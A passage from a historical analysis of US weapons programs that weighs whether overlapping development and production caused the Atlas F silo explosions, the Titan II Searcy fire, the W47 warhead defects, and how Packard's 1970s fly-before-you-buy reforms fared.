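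SAC at first wanted ten exercises in a row on each missile, with the last two successful. It settled for two consecutive successes after realizing how long this would take. If each exercise has a 50% chance of success, getting two in a row takes six attempts on average, or 432 loadings for 72 silos. Later in 1963, SAC began requiring at least one exercise per missile every 90 days.

### Three losses at Walker

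Between June 1963 and May 1964, four Atlas F silos exploded during these exercises. Three belonged to Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one to Altus in Oklahoma.

| Date | Site | Reason for the exercise | Position of the missile | Time from first sign of trouble to explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1963 | Walker 1 | Measuring reliability | In the silo, draining | 11 minutes |
| 13 February 1964 | Walker 5 | Inspection | On the surface | About 40 minutes |
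| 9 March 1964 | Walker 2 | Evaluation of the crew | Stuck three feet up | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 14 May 1964 | Altus 6 | Check after modification | In the silo, draining | 39 minutes |

Three of the crews had more than half an hour to respond, so their instructions mattered as well as the hardware.

A Senate subcommittee under John Stennis questioned Air Force and contractor witnesses that summer. It published the testimony, without the classified parts, as *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964). Simpson's article draws much of its detail from that hearing.

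The contractor handed over the Walker 1 site shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The first exercise there after the handover went well until the crew had lowered the missile and begun draining the oxygen. An indicator then showed the drain valve partly closed, returned to normal and changed again. Technicians sent to check found that pressure in the silo was holding the last door shut. At about the same time, a camera picked up sparks, and within minutes the silo exploded.

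The investigating board could not decide between two causes. Oil or a similar contaminant might have got into the oxygen, or broken bolts might have let part of an oxygen filter move and heat up by friction. Nobody had been required to test the oxygen at the site before the accident. Afterward, the Air Force made crews sample it before each exercise. A few months of loading at a trial silo might have led to the same rule. But contamination can also build up slowly, and the bolts might have come from one bad batch, so such testing might have missed either problem. The accident is therefore only weak evidence against concurrency.

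At Walker 5, a crewman watching the cameras saw liquid pouring off the platform as it rose. The crew suspected it was kerosene and kept the missile on the surface while they investigated. The squadron commander, advised by a crew of evaluators, then ordered a "nonessential" electrical circuit shut down.

The crewman, Allan Kane, explained years later in an account of the accident, *579th SMS* (1999), that the order was meant to cut power to ordinary electrical sockets, which might spark and ignite the vapor. But the same circuit ran the main exhaust fan, the pump for the fire-fighting fog and the pumps that cooled the diesel generators. A generator overheated, and the board concluded that its hot exhaust ignited the kerosene vapor and that the fire burned through control wiring, which opened the missile's main oxygen valve. Two maintenance men working on the missile ran as the oxygen gushed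 out.

The board blamed the commander's order, but it also found design faults in the wiring panel and in the line that should have drained the kerosene. The Air Force began draining that line by hand for 20 minutes before each exercise, and engineers designed a valve to stop the leak. Kane adds that no emergency checklist covered the situation and that the crew were "making some of the procedures up as we went along".

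Of the four Atlas losses, this one is most clearly linked to the schedule. Repeated loadings at one silo could have revealed that a drain line sometimes failed to empty, and rehearsing a shutdown would have revealed what else the "nonessential" circuit powered. But the F model's test silo at Vandenberg was due too late to leave much time to change the checklists, let alone the wiring.

**Walker 2.** The elevator stopped after three feet, and an alarm indicated too much oxygen in the silo. The crew tried to lower the missile, but it did not move. As the liquid oxygen warmed, pressure rose in its tank. The normal remedy was to vent the gas through a valve. The commander of the evaluating crew kept the valve closed because the silo already had too much oxygen, and sent technicians to repair the elevator.

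More than an hour later the valve opened by itself under the pressure and sprayed liquid oxygen over the steel cables holding the platform, and the cold made the cables snap. The missile fell three feet, the wall between its two tanks broke, and the oxygen mixed with the kerosene.

Opening the valve early would have kept the pressure safe, so the board called the basic cause an error of judgment. But the commander had to choose between adding oxygen to an already dangerous silo and letting pressure build in the tank. The elevator had also already jammed, and the designers had put the cables within reach of the spray.

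Crews had run seven exercises at this site, and all had failed. The contractor's last loading before handover was supposed to succeed, so the failures presumably came in Air Force hands. If exercises succeed half the time, a given silo has a 1 in 128 chance of failing seven straight, but among 72 silos with seven attempts each, the chance of at least one such record is 43%. The streak therefore doesn't prove that Walker 2 was worse than the rest, but SAC was about to put liquid oxygen into a silo that had apparently never completed an exercise in Air Force hands. More testing could not have helped much where the Air Force was not acting on the results it had.

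The squadron at Walker lost three of its 12 silos. If four explosions had fallen at random among 72 silos, at least three would have hit the same base about 8% of the time. This is some evidence that Walker was badly run, but not strong evidence, though senators did ask about discipline and housekeeping at Walker and Altus. The crews at Walker also had little time to learn from one another's accidents, because the third explosion came only 25 days after the second. By comparison, General Dynamics, which built the missile, had taken 65 days to issue *Missile 1F Investigation Report* (1962), on a test run of an earlier Atlas F.

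None of the four explosions killed or injured anyone, partly by luck. At Walker 1 the technicians had reached the last door, and at Walker 5 Kane and another airman were in the tunnel to the silo but turned back when the lights dimmed. Construction crews had been less lucky. Judge Van Pelt heard a lawsuit over the death of Stiles Berry, a pipefitter whose employer was installing and testing the propellant system in an Atlas silo in Nebraska.

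### Red Heat, Top Banana and the loss at Altus

Soon after the silos entered service, the Air Force began large programs to correct their shortcomings, Red Heat for Atlas and Top Banana for Titan I. Top Banana included a major change to the oxygen loading system, with safer and more effective valves and connections. These programs are better evidence than any single explosion that concurrency hurt reliability, because they applied to weapons the Air Force had already accepted, though haste may not have caused every fault they corrected.

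Altus 6 had just become the fourth silo at the base to complete the Red Heat work. After such work, crews always ran a test exercise before the contractor returned a site to the Air Force, according to the All Things Atlas Historical Center's *577th SMS*. During this exercise, on 14 May 1964, the crew had almost finished loading the oxygen when sensors detected a leak. They began draining the missile, but a fire broke out. They turned on the fog system, but a valve failed to open and no water came. Thirty-nine minutes after the first alarm, the silo exploded. The blast tore off its 75-ton concrete doors and threw them about 20 feet.

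The board concluded that the most probable cause was a poor fit between two parts of the oxygen line, which met at the base of the platform and separated when the missile rose. The contractor had noticed the misalignment during the modification, and the records showed it as corrected. The test exercise destroyed the silo, but it exposed the bad repair before the missile went back on alert.

Haste contributed indirectly at most. A program that finished testing before building its silos would have needed fewer modifications, so workers would have had fewer chances to misalign a pipe. But the immediate faults were poor workmanship and records that wrongly showed the work as sound, both of which can occur on any schedule.

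A retrofit can thus make a weapon worse. Suppose a modification raises a missile's reliability from 50% to 60%, with a 2% chance of destroying the silo. The expected reliability is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%, so the work is worthwhile, and would be at any risk below about 17%. If the modification raised reliability only from 60% to 61%, a risk above 1.6% would cancel the gain. Minor improvements may therefore not be worth the danger of reopening the propellant system. One loss among four modified silos at Altus is too little evidence to estimate the real risk, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 81%.

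The Altus squadron disbanded in March 1965, ten months after the explosion, although the Air Force had still expected to keep Atlas F for some time when the Senate held its hearing.

Kane recalls that SAC eventually changed the manual so that crews filled the silo's oxygen tanks with liquid nitrogen during exercises. Liquid nitrogen is also extremely cold, so it tests pumps, valves and seals in much the same way as liquid oxygen does, but it cannot feed a fire. Kane was unsure whether the change followed the February explosion or a later one. The substitution needed no new technology, so SAC could have made it before the first exercise.

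### The fire near Searcy

The deadliest retrofit accident involved Titan II, which, unlike Titan I, did not need liquid oxygen. On 9 August 1965, 55 civilian workers were inside a silo near Searcy, Arkansas, that had been on alert since May 1963. The Air Force was strengthening the silo against nuclear attack, and workers were painting, improving the doors and flushing the hydraulic system. They had removed the warhead but left the missile in place, full of propellant.

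At about 1 p.m., fire broke out and smoke filled the silo. The power failed, which stopped the elevator and left one ladder as the way up. Men crowded onto it in the dark, and two became wedged in a narrow section, according to TIME's *Disasters*. Fifty-two workers suffocated, and another drowned in hydraulic fluid. Two escaped through the passage to the control center. The accident remains the deadliest at an American nuclear weapons facility, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*.

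A second disaster nearly followed. With the air conditioning off, the silo warmed to 80°F by ten that night before it began to cool. The missile's oxidizer boils at about 70°F and could have burst its tank.

The Air Force concluded that a welder had accidentally struck a high-pressure hydraulic line with a welding rod, and that the escaping fluid caught fire. Gary Lay, one of the survivors, has always disputed this. He was on level 2, testified that nobody was welding there, and believed that a short circuit started the fire (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2015). In the earlier *Silo fire survivor tells his story* (Hicks, 2000), Lay said a year of court proceedings had pointed to a ruptured line spraying fluid onto a wire. In the first days after the fire, TIME's leading theory was that a spark from a diesel generator on level 3 had started it.

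Accounts of the official finding differ. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas puts the welder on level 3, while the newspaper puts him on level 2. The National Fire Protection Association blamed a cutting torch, according to US Deadly Events' *Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*. A retired Air Force colonel told the newspaper that the man who drowned in hydraulic fluid was the welder. That places the welder near the broken line, which supports the official version, but it doesn't show what broke the line or lit the fluid. Lay's testimony is hard to dismiss, though Lay was new to the site and had just returned from lunch. The accounts from the Air Force and the court proceedings agree that a hydraulic line ruptured.

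The investigators' explanation of why so many died was better supported, and it did not depend on who broke the line. They cited poor ventilation, an elevator without its own power supply and the lack of other exits. In *The Sleeping Giant*, a thesis on the Titan II sites, Anthony (2018) also argues that officials understood the missiles' dangers and did not properly inform workers or neighbors.

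The Searcy fire is only loosely connected with concurrency. The project mainly strengthened the silo rather than repairing faults that testing had missed, and the Air Force might have wanted the same improvements later even in a slower program. It could also have reduced the danger by removing the missile, letting fewer people in at once or installing another way out. The fire does show that a retrofit can have consequences beyond the expense of parts and labor. It also took the silo off alert until September 1966, and the Air Force suspended similar work at other Titan II sites during the investigation.

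Titan II's propellants removed the danger of loading before launch, but they also meant that a fueled missile stood in the silo for years. In 1978 a leak in Kansas led to two deaths. In 1980 a dropped tool punctured a missile's fuel tank near Damascus, Arkansas, and the explosion killed an airman. The same missile had survived the Searcy fire. By then Titan II had been in service for 17 years, far longer than any test program would have lasted.

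### What the investigators could not compare

Accident boards study the silos that exploded, but many of the 68 Atlas F silos that did not explode may have had the same faults. The filter at Walker 1 had broken bolts, for example, but one wrecked silo cannot show how common that damage was. If inspectors had found sound bolts in all 71 other filters, there would be strong reason to suspect the broken ones, whereas broken bolts in 30 of them would suggest that the damage was common and usually harmless.

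Investigators who work backward from an explosion tend to reach someone's last decision first. At Walker 2 this was the decision to keep a valve closed, although the jammed elevator and exposed cables came earlier. Witnesses may also have reasons to withhold information. Kane at first refused to answer questions about a training session that might not have followed procedure, but relented when the investigators promised that they were not trying to punish the crew's commander.

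Finding a cause does not guarantee a repair, either. On 3 October 1963, a stuck valve kept a booster engine from starting on an Atlas F at Vandenberg's test silo, and the missile fell over and exploded, according to the All Things Atlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 45F*. Six months later, the same failure in the other booster destroyed another Atlas F there.

Whether a longer trial would have prevented the silo losses depends partly on how often exercises went wrong. If crews had run one exercise per silo every 90 days, the 72 silos would have had about 290 exercises a year, and four explosions would mean roughly one per 73 exercises, though the true number of exercises may have been quite different. At the estimated rate, a single trial silo running one exercise a week for a year would have had about an even chance of exploding. Lesser warnings, such as a kerosene leak or a jammed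 elevator, would probably have appeared much sooner, when engineers could still have changed the drawings for the other silos.

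## Warhead inspections: the Polaris W47 and other warheads fielded with limited testing

A defective nuclear warhead can look exactly like a working one. In the 1960s, inspectors checked a sample of W47s, the warheads on the Navy's Polaris missiles, and found that many could not finish arming. Submarines had already been carrying W47s on patrol.

### How Polaris reached the sea in 1960

The Navy planned Polaris around a warhead that did not yet exist. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller, of the Livermore laboratory, told Navy planners that Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead weighing 400 pounds by the time such a missile was ready. J. Carson Mark, of the rival Los Alamos laboratory, thought half a megaton was more realistic. According to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1*, the Navy realized that either yield would be enough and went ahead. The W47, which Livermore developed between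 1957 and 1960, yielded about 0.6 megatons and weighed about 720 pounds.

After Sputnik the Navy moved Polaris deployment up to 1960 and accepted a shorter range for the first model. To have a submarine ready in time, the shipyard cut open an attack submarine it was already building and inserted a section for 16 missiles. This became the *George Washington*. Production of the W47 began in April 1960. The *George Washington* fired its first Polaris from underwater in July and left on patrol in November.

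By early 1961 Polaris had made more than 90 test flights, 12 of them from submerged submarines. The Air Force had accepted one model of Atlas after only five flights. The Navy tested its missile well by that standard, but it tested the warhead less thoroughly.

### A safety problem meets a test ban

In a thermonuclear warhead, a small fission bomb called the primary sets off the much more powerful secondary. A warhead is one-point safe if it gives no significant nuclear yield when the explosive in its primary goes off by accident at a single point. The modern American standard, as given in the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an accident will yield more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. In a safety test in 1958, the W47's primary yielded about 100 tons,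 some 50,000 times the four-pound limit.

Livermore needed more nuclear tests to develop a safer primary, but a testing moratorium began before it could complete them. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear testing for a year from 31 October, with possible extensions, while it negotiated a test ban with the Soviet Union. The moratorium lasted until the autumn of 1961.

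Livermore instead added a mechanical device to keep the warhead safe until it was armed. Miller, Brown and Alonso, Livermore managers writing about their own laboratory's warhead, defend this choice in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987). They point out that other weapons had used such devices successfully and that the W47's designers had every confidence in this one.

The B28 bomb had a similar problem with a better outcome. During the moratorium, scientists reanalyzed old data and realized the bomb might not be one-point safe under the worst conditions. Production slowed drastically, and the Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe. An earlier nuclear test had already provided data on a safer design, so the factory could switch to it without a new test. Both laboratories faced the same ban, but the B28's designers had a tested alternative available, the kind of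 backup the RAND economists recommended.

### What the inspections found

Corrosion attacked the W47's safety device, and inspectors found that in many sampled warheads the mechanism would not complete its arming operation. Miller and colleagues report that this meant "a large fraction" of the W47s would be duds, and that the number was increasing as the warheads aged. Engineers found no workable repair for the mechanism, so Livermore replaced the whole primary with one known to be one-point safe, and needed a nuclear test to certify the new combination.

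Writers often put the share of duds at 50% to 75%. Online histories credit this figure to Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, an article about making the later Trident missile and its warheads safer. The figure is secondhand and was published about three decades after the inspections, and the Livermore managers' account of the W47 contains no percentage to confirm it. A similar claim, that 75% of the warheads of one W47 model were thought defective in 1966, circulates without a source. The two claims may share an origin, so they do not corroborate each other.

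The range is plausible, since "a large fraction" would mean much more than 5%, but it is too uncertain to use in calculations. A reliable figure would require the number of warheads inspected, how the inspectors chose them, and the date, because the share of duds was rising. For example, if inspectors had checked 40 warheads at random and found 25 duds, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 77%. If they had picked the oldest or most suspect warheads first, the share of duds in the whole stockpile would have been lower.

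Age also affects how easily inspectors can find such a fault. Suppose 2% of a batch are duds when new, 10% after a year and 50% after several years. A random sample of ten warheads has an 18% chance of including at least one dud when the batch is new, 65% after a year and 99.9% after several years. A single inspection of that size before deployment would therefore probably pass the batch. To find the fault reliably before it disabled much of the batch, inspectors would have to check far more warheads early on.

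Inspectors also found corrosion in the W47's fissile material during maintenance, and Livermore used a nuclear test to determine how much corrosion was acceptable. The Navy then withdrew the warheads that exceeded the limit. Another nuclear test showed that the primary was vulnerable to the effects of Soviet missile defenses, which led to a further modification.

### Why 90 flights did not reveal the fault

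Polaris crews, like Minuteman crews, flew their test missiles without live nuclear warheads. A successful flight showed that Polaris could deliver a W47 to its target, but not whether the warhead would arm after two years in a submarine. More flights would not have revealed the problem, because none of them exercised the part that was failing.

Reliability is a product, so a bad warhead can undo the work spent on a good missile. Suppose 70% of Polaris missiles launch and fly correctly, and a planner assumes that 95% of the warheads work. Overall reliability is then about 0.67, and the planner assigns three missiles to each target for a 95% chance that at least one works. If the failures are independent, this is what happens when the assumption about the warhead is wrong:

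| Share of duds | Overall reliability | Actual chance with three missiles | Missiles needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 96% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 73% | 7 |
| 75% | 0.18 | 44% | 16 |

Each submarine carried sixteen missiles. The real situation could have been worse than the table indicates, because warheads of the same age in the same submarine would tend to corrode at around the same time.

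On 6 May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris with a live W47 warhead toward an open stretch of the Pacific, and the warhead exploded with its full yield. The United States has never repeated this kind of test with a long-range ballistic missile, and a 1963 treaty confined its nuclear tests to underground sites. The shot proved that the whole sequence could work, but it was very weak evidence about the stockpile, because a single shot would have succeeded half the time even if half of all W47s had been duds. Technicians had also modified the warhead beforehand, so it may not have represented the ones on patrol.

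Underground tests could not have established the warhead's reliability statistically either. According to Miller and colleagues, a design usually received fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and service. Even ten successes in ten tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the reliability was at least 74%. According to the National Academy of Sciences, nuclear tests across the American stockpile were always too few to measure reliability, so the laboratories relied on inspecting the nuclear parts. Inspectors found the W47's arming fault, for example, without exploding anything.

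### The dispute of 1987

The W47 became a subject of public argument two decades later, when Congress was debating tighter limits on nuclear testing. In 1983 J. W. Rosengren, a defense consultant, cited past warhead problems to argue that a test ban would undermine the stockpile. Ray Kidder, a senior Livermore physicist, examined those cases in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* (1986). After Rosengren defended the report, Kidder replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* (1987) that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile, so their problems did not show whether thoroughly tested weapons would stay reliable under a ban.

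Members of Congress then asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question. The laboratory agreed and had George Miller, its associate director for defense systems, write a separate report with Paul Brown and Carol Alonso. Both reports came out in October 1987.

Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) reviewed 14 problem designs and concluded that they had little or no relevance to the 1987 stockpile. Nine of the problems dated from the 1960s. Kidder blamed the rush to build and deploy weapons during the moratorium, which led to a stockpile "very poorly tested by today's standards" (quoted in Mello's *No Serious Problems*, a 1995 review for a Livermore watchdog group).

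Miller and colleagues counted 15 designs, about a third of those deployed since 1958, that had needed nuclear tests after deployment. In each case, they wrote, experts had thought the weapon reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. They rejected Kidder's standard because "there is no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon". No budget would cover a nuclear test at every temperature, age and storage condition, and designers could not foresee later safety rules.

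These positions are less opposed than they sound, because experts can sincerely believe that a weapon is adequately tested and be wrong. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether such mistakes would recur, which depended on whether they came from unusual circumstances that had passed or from limits to knowledge that would always apply. Each side's explanation fits some warheads better than others.

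The W47 is the hardest case for Miller and colleagues. They concede in their report that the moratorium prevented the tests Livermore needed for a one-point safe design, so the designers knew something was missing. The designers were confident in the substitute, but they had not tested the design they wanted.

But Kidder's explanation is incomplete too. Exploding a new W47 in Nevada would not have revealed the fault, because the mechanism would not yet have corroded. More nuclear tests would instead have helped by giving Livermore a safe primary that did not need the mechanism. To find the corrosion, engineers had to store warheads in realistic conditions and operate the mechanism from time to time. The moratorium allowed this, but the schedule left little time for it because the first patrol began only seven months after production started.

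Livermore developed the W45 warhead partly during the test moratorium, and it entered the stockpile in 1962 for use on the Navy's Terrier missile and other weapons. When the laboratory tested it under aged conditions, it gave half its expected yield. The designers could calculate how fast its radioactive material would decay, but had misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion. Livermore needed five tests to establish the yields of the different versions and change the maintenance procedure. The W45's chemical explosive also deformed permanently with age, and a modified version required another test.

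Miller and colleagues are probably right that the designers saw no reason to worry about the W45, although Kidder is right that nobody had done the test that mattered. The same misunderstanding of aging turned out to affect seven designs, including the B28. The B28's inclusion favors Miller's side because its designers had finished the tests behind it in 1956, two years before the moratorium, so a gap in knowledge existed before the rush. A version of the B28 was the warhead on Thor, Jupiter and the Atlas D, and another affected warhead, the W59, went on Minuteman I. A mistaken assumption had spread through several missile programs at once, although its effects varied and some weapons needed only changes in maintenance.

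The W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, is the strongest example supporting Kidder's argument. In 1959, two accidents with the type of explosive it used killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer explosive, but because of the moratorium it could check the new design only with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Nuclear testing resumed in late 1961, but Los Alamos was so confident in the design that it did not test it right away. The warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When the laboratory later tested it, the yield was only a fraction of what was expected, too low for the Army to use. Within three months, Los Alamos had redesigned the warhead and successfully tested the new version.

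Los Alamos tested a later warhead, the W80 for an air-launched cruise missile, at its lowest operating temperature just as it was ready for deployment. Its primary gave a small fraction of the expected yield, although non-nuclear tests at the same temperature had shown no problem. The failure was much like the W52's, but this time the test came early enough for the laboratory to correct the design before the warhead entered the stockpile.

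### Were the hurried warheads worse?

If the rush caused the problems, warheads designed around the moratorium should have needed more correction than later ones, and the counts in the *Report to Congress* weakly support this. Five of the 10 new designs deployed between the end of the moratorium and 1964 developed problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve, while three of the 11 deployed after 1970 needed additional tests. With so few designs, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The counts also partly reflect how much testing the laboratories did, since they find more problems when they test more.

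Warheads developed when no test moratorium was in force could also decay. The explosive in the W68, the warhead for Polaris's successor, Poseidon, decomposed and damaged the detonators. Livermore rebuilt every W68 with a more stable explosive, but a test of the rebuilt version gave less yield than expected, and Livermore had not explained why by 1987. According to Mello, Kidder found that the W68 was the only American weapon to develop reliability problems after more than four years in the stockpile.

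Mello also describes a government study covering 30 years of the stockpile, which found that the rate of repairs and modifications fell as weapons got older. This is compatible with some faults growing with age if most faults appear early and technicians remove them. A design can become more dependable over the years because inspectors catch the few defects that are spreading. The same study found about 300 problems of all kinds, of which fewer than 10% would have cut a weapon's chance of reaching its certified yield by ten percentage points or more. The W47 was an unusually bad case among American warheads.

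The National Academy of Sciences later largely agreed with Kidder, judging that almost all the disputed problems either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from inadequate testing during development. However, it cited Kidder's own 1986 and 1987 papers for this judgment, so it added little independent evidence. Experience since the last American nuclear test in 1992 provides a separate check. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported major successes in finding and resolving stockpile problems during the previous decade, all without nuclear explosions. This supports Kidder's forecast about mature, tested designs, but it does not extend to the W52.

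### A forbidden test is different from a postponed one

The missile builders at least kept testing while their factories produced. During the moratorium the United States kept producing warheads after nuclear testing had stopped altogether, and seven new designs entered the stockpile. The three warheads in the dispute differ in how far the ban was responsible:

| Warhead | Evidence missing at deployment | What stood in the way |
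|---|---|---|
| W47 | Nuclear tests of a safer primary | The ban |
| W47 | Long storage trials of the safety device | The schedule |
| W45 | A nuclear test under aged conditions | The ban until late 1961, then the designers' confidence |
| W52 | A nuclear test with the new explosive | The ban until late 1961, then the designers' confidence |

Only the W52, in its last months before deployment, closely resembles ordinary concurrency. Los Alamos was then free to test, the Army could have waited, and the repair took three months once the fault was known. It would be unfair to the Navy to blame concurrency for the W47 in the same way, because in 1960 nobody knew whether the testing moratorium would last another year or become a permanent treaty. Polaris was also built for a small warhead, so the Navy could not simply substitute an older, heavier one.

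The ban did not force the government to deploy the W47. The government could have sent fewer submarines to sea with the warhead, or set aside some warheads in 1960 and checked their safety devices every few months. Neither step required a nuclear test. Setting warheads aside would not have delayed the first patrol, and the Navy would have learned about the corrosion while there were fewer W47s to rebuild.

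Livermore needed a nuclear test to certify the replacement primary, and it could hold one only because the superpowers had resumed testing. If the moratorium had become permanent, the Navy would have had to choose among warheads that increasingly failed to arm, warheads that were less safe in an accident, and an untested replacement.

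## Before and after: the fly-before-you-buy reforms

In 1969 the Pentagon began pressing the services to finish more testing before starting production. If overlap had caused much of the earlier trouble, programs begun under the new policy should have done better than those of the 1960s.

### Why concurrency lost favor

During the 1960s the services used concurrency for aircraft as well as missiles. *The Laird-Packard Way* (Fredrickson 2020), an Air Force officer's study of the reforms, calls the results disastrous for the F-111 strike aircraft, the C-5 transport and the F-14 fighter. The C-5A needed new wings. In March and April 1968 the Air Force lost three of the first six F-111s it sent to Vietnam, though three losses cannot show whether concurrency was to blame.

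David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, became deputy secretary of defense in January 1969. That May he named three problems with weapon programs: designs were too complex, development and production overlapped too much, and managers changed jobs too often. He also had less money to work with, since the defense budget's purchasing power fell 16% between fiscal years 1969 and 1971, according to Fredrickson's figures.

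Under Robert McNamara, the Pentagon had assumed it could choose between designs using paper studies and simulations, and that development would go more or less to plan. *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness* (Dews, Smith and colleagues, 1979), a RAND survey of the reforms, contrasts this with David Packard's view that development was highly uncertain. Packard told Congress in September 1971 that two practices had consistently led to excessive costs and poor results: relying on paper analysis and starting production before development was far enough along. Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping* reproduces the testimony.

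### Prototypes and fly-offs

Acquisition Talk's *Packard's fly-before-you-buy principle* quotes testimony in which Packard described two versions of the policy. For the A-X, an aircraft to support ground troops, two companies built development models, and the Air Force flew them against each other before choosing the winner, which became the A-10. Developing two competing bombers would have cost too much, so one contractor built B-1 prototypes for the Air Force to test before any production decision. The Air Force had only prototypes when President Carter canceled the B-1, so it had no fleet to repair.

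Packard distinguished early prototypes, which show whether a design is feasible and useful, from later ones that resemble the production model and allow thorough engineering tests. An early fly-off can show which of two aircraft is better at its job, but the later prototypes and the tests that follow matter more for reliability.

Congress was cautious about paying for prototypes. Packard requested $67.5 million for 12 programs in 1971 and received $12 million for two. One was a lightweight fighter competition that led to both the F-16 and the F/A-18.

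Packard also set up a council of senior officials to review each major program at three milestones, the last being the decision to start production. A service now had to defend that decision to people outside the program, a step that Schriever's short chain of approvals had largely avoided.

### What the 1970 study found

The production review was useful only if test results reached it in time. President Nixon had appointed a Blue Ribbon Defense Panel to study the Pentagon. Its staff interviewed more than 60 people with experience of operational testing and published their findings in the *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970).

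The staff found that operational testers usually waited for production weapons. By the time they had enough of them, it was too late to influence the production decision or even to change the design much. The staff thought operational testing was unlikely to inform that decision unless the Pentagon radically changed how it bought weapons. They wrote that it could make a major contribution if the services reduced concurrency and tested true prototypes before production. Concurrency therefore made even proper testing less useful, because the results came too late to inform the production decision.

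The staff also found a growing tendency to treat success in developmental tests as proof that a weapon would work in combat. A weapon can meet every specification in its contract and still fail when ordinary crews operate it, or when the enemy has changed tactics since engineers wrote the specifications.

Few testers were independent. The Army's testers belonged to the command that developed its equipment. The Navy had an independent force of about 1,400 people that reported to the service's chief, but it relied more on the judgment of experienced officers than on careful measurement. The Pentagon's own operational testing office, created in 1966, was a small unit inside the directorate responsible for development, and some of the services' testers did not know it existed.

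The staff made an exception for strategic missiles, where they thought the Pentagon supervised operational testing adequately. SAC's planned samples of Minuteman missiles were a clear improvement over the first Atlas launches.

Packard responded with three memoranda in 1971, which Hutchison (2014) describes in *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation*. In February he gave the services until the end of June to separate their operational testers from their developers. In April he required them to submit test results before the production review, where a new deputy director for testing would make an independent recommendation. In August he added that this official should check at the earlier milestones whether the planned tests covered the right issues. But the deputy director still worked for the Pentagon's chief of research and engineering, whose main business was developing weapons.

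### RAND's comparison of two decades

Dews and colleagues examined 32 major programs that entered full-scale development in the 1970s, using the Pentagon's reports up to March 1978. They divided each program's results by the goals set when full-scale development began, arranging the ratios so that 1.0 meant a program had met its goal exactly and a higher number meant it had done worse.

| | Average ratio | Range | Compared with a similar set from the 1960s |
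|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1.00 | about 0.5–2.1 | Equal or slightly better |
| Schedule | 1.13 | about 0.8–2.1 | Equal or slightly better |
| Cost | 1.20 | about 0.7–2.2 | Closer to the goal by 10 to 20 percentage points |

The cost figures exclude inflation and changes in the number of weapons ordered. A few programs with large overruns raised the average, but the median overrun was only 6%.

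The programs had also become less concurrent. They now did much more testing before the production decision, and by that point they had met a high percentage of their performance goals. The researchers found it plausible that the reforms were the main reason costs had improved.

However, the 1970s programs were younger, and costs tend to rise as a program goes on. Among the 17 that were more than three years into full-scale development, the average overrun was 34%. Annual cost growth is a fairer comparison. It was about 5 to 6 percentage points in the 1970s and 7 to 8 in the 1960s. At the midpoints of those ranges, the overrun after six years would be 33% for a 1970s program and 45% for a 1960s program, which is still an improvement, but a modest one.

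Reducing concurrency was only one of Packard's ten main policies. Others included independent cost estimates, better training for managers and competition between contractors. Dews and colleagues thought it infeasible to measure what each policy contributed. Some changes had also begun earlier. For example, managers' time in the job had been rising since the mid-1960s.

The comparison of programs with and without competing hardware has a similar weakness. Costs grew 16% in programs with substantial competition and 53% in those without it. Both samples were small, and the Pentagon did not choose programs for competition at random. Packard exempted the B-1 because of its high cost, and expensive, ambitious programs may overrun more under any policy.

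Prototypes may also have improved the cost-growth ratios by changing the initial estimate. Suppose an aircraft will eventually cost $12 million. If officials estimate $8 million from paper studies, measured cost growth is 50%. If they fly a prototype first and then estimate $10 million, it is 20%, although the aircraft costs the same. The better estimate still helps Congress decide whether to buy the aircraft.

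The Pentagon kept total spending close to plan mainly by buying fewer weapons. In the RAND sample, savings from cuts in quantity almost exactly offset all the cost increases. A program could therefore stay within its budget and still leave the service with fewer weapons than planned.

The survey is reasonable evidence that testing earlier did not make programs miss their goals more often, and weaker evidence that it saved money. None of the 31 programs with cost data was complete by March 1978. The survey's largest gap, for comparison with the early missiles, is reliability over years of service. It cannot show whether weapons developed under Packard's rules broke down less than Atlas or Minuteman.

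### The complaint about time

By the late 1970s, officials worried more about delay. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, warned that new weapons were taking longer to reach the field. Some observers blamed Packard's rules on testing before production.

The board's own findings gave them little support. Full-scale development was taking about as long as before. The delays came before the Pentagon approved full-scale development and during production.

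In data on 34 aircraft from about 30 years, Dews and colleagues found that the time from the start of development to first flight had barely changed, but the time between delivery of the first aircraft and the 200th had more than doubled. They attributed the slower deliveries to funding. If the Pentagon spends $100 million a month on a fighter, buying 200 takes 20 months at $10 million each and 40 months at $20 million each. Starting production before testing is finished does not reduce that delay.

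The A-10, F-16 and F-18 are harder to classify because each had a separate prototype phase. They took longer than the trend for other aircraft when measured from the start of that phase, but were generally faster when measured from the approval of full-scale development. Three aircraft are too few to show whether a prototype saves later work or simply adds a step.

Even so, overlap between development and production returned in the 1980s. President Reagan revived the B-1 as the B-1B, and this time the Air Force produced the bomber while contractors were still developing its defensive electronics, which had problems for years. By 1988, Glass was classifying 13 of 31 major programs as highly concurrent.

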